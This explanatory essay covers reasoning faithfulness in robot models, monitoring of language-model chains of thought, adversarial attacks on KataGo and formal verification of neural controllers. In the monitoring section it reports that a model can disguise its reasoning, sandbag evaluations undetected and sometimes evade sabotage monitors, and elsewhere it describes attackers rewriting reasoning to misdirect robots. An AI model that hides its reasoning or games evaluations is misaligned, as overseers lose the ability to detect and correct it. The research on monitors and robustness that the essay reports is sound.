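A robot may write that it will pick up a cup but then take a spoon, and an observer can see the mismatch. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls this kind of mismatch between a written plan and the physical outcome the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap".

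The robot may also do what it wrote, but for a different reason. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) uses the example of a car that says it is changing lanes because something is blocking the road. If that is the reason, the car should stay in its lane when the obstruction is removed. If it changes lanes anyway, the explanation was false, even though it matched the action. Reasoning is *faithful* when it reflects the process that produced the action. The paper notes that text can improve performance without being faithful.

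The training data give some reason to doubt the explanations. Zawalski and colleagues started with recordings of a robot that people had operated by remote control. They gave a separate language model the task, a description of the scene and the robot's movements, and had it write a plan and explain each step. Their policy therefore learned to imitate explanations written after the fact by a model that had not chosen the movements. They warn that the policy could write a plan and then deviate from it, though they found that the text usually agreed with the action.

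In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested the connection by changing the text. They ran ten simulated tabletop tasks with DeepThinkVLA, a model with 2.9 billion weights that writes a short passage before each chunk of ten actions. A program replaced object names with wrong ones, for example changing "turn on the stove" to "turn on the cream cheese box". The researchers could make this swap in the instruction, in the robot's own reasoning, or in both, and they ran 600 trials of each combination.

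| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | The robot's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

The robot received the same wrong instruction in the last two rows, so the 47.8-point difference comes from correcting the reasoning text. Performance improved on all ten tasks. The correction would have had no effect if the network had already made its decision from the image and instruction alone.

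Even so, the text carries only part of the decision. Before the experiment, Trinh and colleagues had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but it stayed 38 points below. In the second row, the robot still did the right thing about three quarters of the time while its reasoning named the wrong objects. Someone who relied on the text in those trials would have expected the wrong action. (Most of the substituted objects weren't on the table, so the robot often couldn't have followed the text. A wrong name that matched something within reach might have had more influence.)

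The size of these effects is also uncertain because the researchers inserted the text in a slightly different format from the robot's own and checked the effect of the format on only one action. The tests used the LIBERO simulator, and *LIBERO-RIG* notes that objects there don't move on their own. A robot therefore loses nothing by stopping to write, so the results don't show how written reasoning would perform when the robot must react to a moving object, such as an approaching ball.

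The effect of the stated reasoning also depends on the task and the model. The ten tasks above share one scene, so the robot needs language to know which task to do. On three other sets of tasks, where the scene reveals more about the goal, swapping names in the reasoning lowered the success rate by only 3 to 6 points. In an earlier study that Trinh and colleagues describe, researchers gave the robot model GraspVLA an instruction for one task and reasoning for another. The robot completed the task in the reasoning in 94.2 per cent of trials and never completed the task in the instruction.

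A person who can edit a robot's written reasoning can correct the robot, but an attacker with the same access can misdirect it. Trinh and colleagues point out that common safeguards, such as filtering instructions or asking a person to approve them, don't check the reasoning.

### Harder tasks and quieter models

Large language models now use much longer chains of thought than robots do, and AI companies monitor them for signs of misbehaviour. In 2025, Scott Emmons, Erik Jenner and colleagues argued for this kind of monitoring. As Trinh and colleagues summarise it, if a model can't solve a task without writing out its reasoning, the necessary computation must appear in the text, where a monitor can see it. They also inserted a wrong intermediate step into the text and found that the final answer changed to match.

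A transformer produces each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers, so it must store the intermediate results of any calculation too long for one pass, usually in the text it writes. This makes a long calculation hard to hide, although the text might not reveal the reasons for an easy choice.

Early in 2026, the evidence looked fairly reassuring. *OpenAI Finds AI Reasoning Models Cant Hide Their Thinking* (Bishop, 2026) describes an OpenAI study of 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. The researchers told the models to control their reasoning in simple ways, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters, and the models mostly failed. Models that can't do this are unlikely to be able to disguise a plan in their reasoning.

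Six months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) warns that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent for such control, up from 16.1 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes escaped detection when told to carry out sabotage.

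OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit Emmons and colleagues' argument. But The Stack quotes Astra's system card, OpenAI's longer safety document, as reporting significantly lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". This suggests that the decline isn't confined to short answers, although length isn't the same as difficulty.

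Monitorability is also narrower than faithfulness. According to the system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, it measures how far the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. A model could score well and still give false reasons for ordinary decisions, such as which chess move to play.

Critics expect stated reasoning to become less informative as models change. *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that stated reasoning will very probably stop serving its present purpose within a year. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has defended it, yet Gizmodo notes that he co-signed a paper in 2025 that called the chain of thought valuable but "fragile".

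One concern is that a change in architecture could let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses *looped transformers*, which pass activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, so longer calculations can take place inside the network. The Sokoban network already plans in this way, without words. Several experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody can read any of the steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning monitorable.

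Another objection is that monitors can do well on average and still fail on exactly the inputs where no other safeguard would catch the problem. Trinh and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Shiromani and Richter found this when studying attackers who could write directly into the chain of thought.

Emmons and colleagues' argument is sound, but it applies only while the task requires the text, and that can change with each new model. Researchers can check by deleting the text and measuring how much performance falls. Trinh and colleagues say that a test of this kind, with empty reasoning, would be a useful addition to their own experiments. They also report that emptying the written plan of another robot model, CoTinyVLA, lowered its success rate, so that model relies on its plan to some extent.

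The champion-beating drone policies would fail this check because they fly without any text. Designers could train one to describe its next manoeuvre, and the description might be accurate, but the policy wouldn't need it to fly. The same is true of Leela's network, which doesn't need text to play chess. If either produced explanations in words, researchers would still have to compare them with the network's activations and behaviour.

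## Hidden failures of strong policies, and guarantees without understanding

A win rate is an average over the games a policy has played. A policy can win nearly all of them and still make mistakes a beginner would avoid, if ordinary opponents rarely create the situations that cause those mistakes. The best-documented case is KataGo, an open-source Go program that plays far better than the best humans when it uses search.

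In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, so much of the skill is judging which groups are safe.

### An opponent trained against one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a network solely to beat KataGo. It started from random play and practised against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers therefore needed to run that network, but they didn't use its weights.

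The researchers' first attacker beat KataGo without search in 99.9 per cent of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. They then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker plays poorly and lets KataGo take a large lead, but induces it to build a group of stones that forms a closed loop. The attacker then slowly surrounds the loop and captures it. In one game they analysed, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was above 90 per cent before move 10. The attacker began the encirclement at move 74, and until move 189 KataGo could have saved the loop with a move that even a near-beginner might find. In such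 games, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

The attacker also won most games against the unprotected version, even when KataGo searched heavily:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

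Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best people at 4,096 simulations. More search helps KataGo against the attacker, but not enough to be a practical defence, and ten million simulations take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The attacker used only 600 simulations, and its training took about 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo. The attacker is a weak player in general. A novice on the team beat it, and it earned a novice's rank over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server.

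Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned to play the attack without a computer by studying the attacker's games. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on the same server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since beaten several other strong Go programs the same way.

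### Attempts to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, started 0.08 per cent of its training games from hand-picked positions with loops. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 400 test games against the new network when KataGo used search. The researchers then trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, and it won 47 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations. It still captured loops, but built them in a different part of the board.

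Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and tried two more. They trained new attackers against each one:

| Repair | Attack | Program's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop positions in training, December 2023 network | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| More positions added, May 2024 network | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
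| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same network | Another kind of loop | 512 | 81% |
| A transformer network | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating a board position then stops KataGo from taking a stone back. This weakness does not involve loops. Search makes some attacks less successful. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the loop attack on the December 2023 network won only 27 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations. Pelrine also beat that network by hand in March 2024, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, but KataGo was using only one simulation per move.

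In the nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training a new attacker against the improved KataGo. With at least some search, each version learned to beat the attackers it had met, but not new ones. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games took less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the network it defeated. It won only 4 per cent at 4,096 simulations, so the training did make KataGo harder to exploit.

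Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer to test whether convolution caused the weakness. KataGo's convolutional networks, like the Sokoban network, mostly pass information between neighbouring squares. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for judging groups that fails on large ones. A transformer can connect any two squares directly. Theirs won two of three games against professionals but had the same weakness, so convolution can't be the only cause. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program playing against itself is unlikely to explore strange traps, but they didn't test this.

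Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined both kinds of layer in one network and lowered the measured probability of a successful attack from 70.44 to 23.91 per cent. They measured this on 24 games that the original attacker had already played, so the result doesn't show how the network would do against a new attacker trained to beat it. The other repairs failed against attackers trained in that way.

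According to KataGo's training site, self-play began switching to transformer networks in August 2026, and the highest-rated network appears to be one of them. The site rates networks on games against other KataGo networks, so the ratings are weak evidence of how well a network resists attacks of this kind. It's unclear whether the new networks would withstand a newly trained attacker, and the earlier transformer's failure is a reason for doubt.

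KataGo remains stronger than any human in ordinary play. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone head start. Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, values that head start at 18 points and quotes Shin as saying people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". Pelrine had given a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and still won. The two played different versions under different conditions, but the contrast is large enough to show that a program's strength against good play is a poor guide to its strength against someone who knows its weakness.

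### Whether looking inside found the flaw

The attacker found the loop attack by playing against KataGo, not by interpreting its network, and Wang and colleagues learned of the weakness only afterwards.

They then looked for its traces in the activations. They compared pairs of positions that differed in one or two stones, so that only one contained a complete loop but the state of the game was almost the same. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels changed across the whole board, while earlier layers showed no comparable change. The same channels also differed between the old network and one that had trained on loop positions. As a check, the researchers changed a stone in a position where the loop was already broken, and these channels no longer stood out.

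This is good evidence that the channels are connected with loops. But the researchers didn't change the channels to see whether KataGo's judgement improved, so they haven't shown that the channels cause the mistake. The old and retrained networks began to differ noticeably between layers 16 and 22, so the error may start there and become most visible only in layer 26.

Wu proposes that the network counts the same liberties several times. If information about liberties passes from stone to stone, it stops at the end of a straight chain, but in a loop it returns to where it started, and a network that can't detect this may add it again. A loop with three liberties could then appear to have six after one extra lap and nine after two. This would explain why KataGo rates such groups as very safe, and because loops are rare in normal play, the error would do little harm in training. However, KataGo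 already receives some liberty counts from a hand-written routine, so a simple miscount may not be the whole explanation.

The internal analysis didn't produce the repair either. Wu added examples to the training data, including the same loop with different numbers of liberties, and relied on training to change the network.

Internal explanations of other policies have also come after the failures were known. Researchers traced Leela's hesitation over mate in one only after they had seen it. The Sokoban researchers also started from a known failure, although their account led to the 40 by 40 repair. The collisions between drones whose policies had been trained alone were predictable from the policies' inputs.

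One reason may be that researchers need a question to start from when they analyse a network's internals. A researcher who suspects that loops cause trouble can compare positions with and without them. Without that suspicion, the researcher has no reason to single out two or three channels among the thousands in the network. People can also find weak spots by composing unusual positions. Wang and colleagues present one in which Black can win by joining two groups whenever White threatens to separate them. This is simple for a person, but when KataGo plays both sides, it loses 40 per cent of the games as Black.

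### Bounding where a machine can go

Engineers can leave a machine's neural network unexplained and instead prove that it never leads the machine into a dangerous state. The proof needs a model of how the machine moves, limits on disturbances and sensor errors, and a written definition of danger.

*Reachability analysis* begins with a set of possible starting states. It calculates a set that contains every state the machine could be in one step later, and repeats this for each following step. If none of the sets includes a dangerous state, the machine is safe for that many steps. A set may include states the machine can't reach, which makes the analysis cautious, but it must not omit any that the machine can reach.

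For a calculation by hand, take a simplified cart with a position x but no speed. There is a wall 1.5 metres from the mark on each side. At every step,

new x = x + ½u + w

where u is the controller's output and w is a gust of wind that moves the cart by at most 0.1 metres in either direction. The controller is a network with two ReLUs, which turn negative inputs into zero:

u = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

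Suppose the cart starts between −1 and 1. Each ReLU's output is then between 0 and 1, so u is between −1 and 1. Adding the largest values gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.6, which is beyond the wall. But these values can't occur together, because at x = 1 the controller outputs −1.

The engineer can correct this by treating positive and negative positions separately. On each side of zero, one ReLU is off and the network reduces to u = −x, so the new position is ½x + w. The table shows the greatest possible distance from the mark under both calculations.

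| Step | ReLUs bounded together over the whole range | Each side of zero treated separately |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 m | 1.00 m |
| 1 | 1.60 m | 0.60 m |
| 2 | 2.50 m | 0.40 m |
| 3 | 3.85 m | 0.30 m |

In the last column, the cart is back inside its starting range after one step. The same argument then applies to every later step, so the cart can never reach the wall.

Splitting the range worked because there were only two ReLUs. MonoRace's policy has far too many to check every combination. Verification programs therefore also use shapes that record how quantities depend on one another, which rules out impossible combinations without splitting. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses one family of such shapes. Engineers can also calculate backwards, from dangerous states to the states that could lead to them,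 and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) draws on research into both forward and backward calculation.

Small excesses compound when the controller acts often. MonoRace sends about 8,500 sets of commands in a 17-second race. If each step made the calculated set 0.1 per cent too wide and nothing shrank it again, the final set would be almost 5,000 times too wide and prove nothing. One remedy is to train controllers whose bounds stay tight. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes bounds that a learning program can differentiate, and so can tighten by adjusting the network.

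### What a proof has to assume

The cart's proof assumed that the controller knows the exact position. If the controller's position reading can be wrong by up to e metres, the new position in the worst case on one side is ½x − ½e + w, and the cart can end up as far as e + 0.2 metres from the mark. The proof holds only for errors of up to 1.3 metres.

Some MonoRace flights crashed because the drone's position estimate was wrong, and a proof that assumed small sensor errors would not have covered them. A proof for MonoRace would also need to allow for large errors in its model of the drone's motion, because the real forces on the drone sometimes differed greatly from the nominal ones.

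*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses controllers that must act without the exact state. Hamilton-Jacobi methods treat disturbances as an opponent and compute a value function for the worst case. In their classic form, they store that function on a grid of states. With 50 grid points for each number in the state, a machine described by two numbers needs 2,500 entries, and one described by six needs about 16 billion. MonoRace's position, motion, tilt and motor speeds come to 16 numbers, which would need about 10²⁷ entries. This growth is why the size of the state, as well as the number of weights in the policy, limits what engineers can verify, though newer methods try to avoid the full grid.

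Cameras make the assumptions harder to state, because no short formula describes every image a drone might see. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) combines logical proof with *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that uses recorded errors to set a limit on future ones. If 99 recorded errors are ranked from smallest to largest, the next error has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 95th, provided that the new conditions resemble the recorded ones. Unfamiliar lighting could break that condition. A 95 per cent limit for one reading is also much weaker than a 95 per cent guarantee for a whole flight, which contains thousands of readings.

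Verification programs can contain errors too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on an annual competition held by the programs' developers, cites work on detecting *unsoundness*, in which a program reports a false statement as proved.

### Certificates and backup controllers

A *certificate* is a formula that proves something about all future states at once, so the engineer doesn't have to follow the machine step by step. A *Lyapunov function* works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If it falls at every moment until the machine reaches its target, the machine must settle there. For the original cart, with u = −2x − 3v, one such function is

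V = (2x + v)² + (x + v)²

The expressions in brackets are the two parts of a disturbance that linearization showed to be shrinking, so V always falls unless the cart is already at rest on the mark.

A *barrier certificate* draws a boundary that the machine can't cross. Suppose the cart starts short of the mark, where x is negative, and must never roll past it. Take

B = 2x + v

When B is zero or less, the cart's speed is at most twice the distance left. At the mark, the cart must therefore be stopped or moving backwards, so it can't roll past. B changes at the rate 2v + u, so to keep B from becoming positive, the controller must brake with a strength of at least 2v whenever B reaches zero. The cart formula does this, since x = −v/2 when B is zero, which gives u = v − 3v = −2v.

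The certificate doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its actions anywhere else. A network with millions of unexplained weights is just as safe as the formula if it meets this condition and reacts continuously, and if the brakes are strong enough. A controller that people can read may still need a proof. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* (2026) applies verification to controllers based on optimal control.

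Engineers can also enforce a condition that they can't prove the network will meet. A *backup controller* checks each action before the machine carries it out, and takes over if the action would make a safe stop impossible. People have to understand the check and how the machine stops, but not the network. Suppose a cart is moving at 2 m/s toward a wall 1.2 metres away, and its brakes can slow it at 2 m/s². At speed v it needs v²/4 metres to stop. If the network's next action is to coast for a tenth of a second, the cart will then be 1 metre from the wall and need exactly 1 metre to stop, so the backup allows it. If the action is to accelerate at 1 m/s² for that time, the cart will be 0.995 metres from the wall and need 1.10 metres, so the backup brakes instead.

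The protection slows the drone. At MonoRace's top speed of 28.2 m/s, a drone that could brake at 20 m/s² would need about 20 metres to stop. A backup that always kept that much space free would prevent many of the close passes through gates that make racing policies fast. It would also rely on the same position estimate as the network, unless it had its own sensors.

### Why a Go program is harder to guarantee

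KataGo's rule against early passing was a small backup controller. It completely stopped the passing trick because a program can check whether a pass might still change the result. KataGo also has a hand-written routine for *ladders*, long zigzag chases across the board that networks often misjudge.

A rule that KataGo must never lose a group it could save would be much harder to enforce. The rules of Go define exactly when a group dies, but checking whether it can survive may require working through an enormous number of replies. KataGo uses a neural network because nobody can do that calculation in full.

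Engineers can cover a whole range of cart positions in one calculation because moving the cart by a millimetre hardly changes what happens next. In Go, a single stone can decide whether a large group lives, so a proof about one position may not apply to a nearly identical one. A Go program also faces an opponent who looks for positions it handles badly, whereas disturbances to the cart, such as gusts of wind, aren't chosen to exploit the controller's weaknesses.

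Developers could probably write a routine for loops, as they did for ladders. Wang and colleagues point out that such fixes only work for known flaws, and a routine for loops would have done nothing against the gift attack. Racing against other drones combines both kinds of problem. Engineers can write down that a drone must not touch a gate, but whether it should risk overtaking is a matter of judgement.
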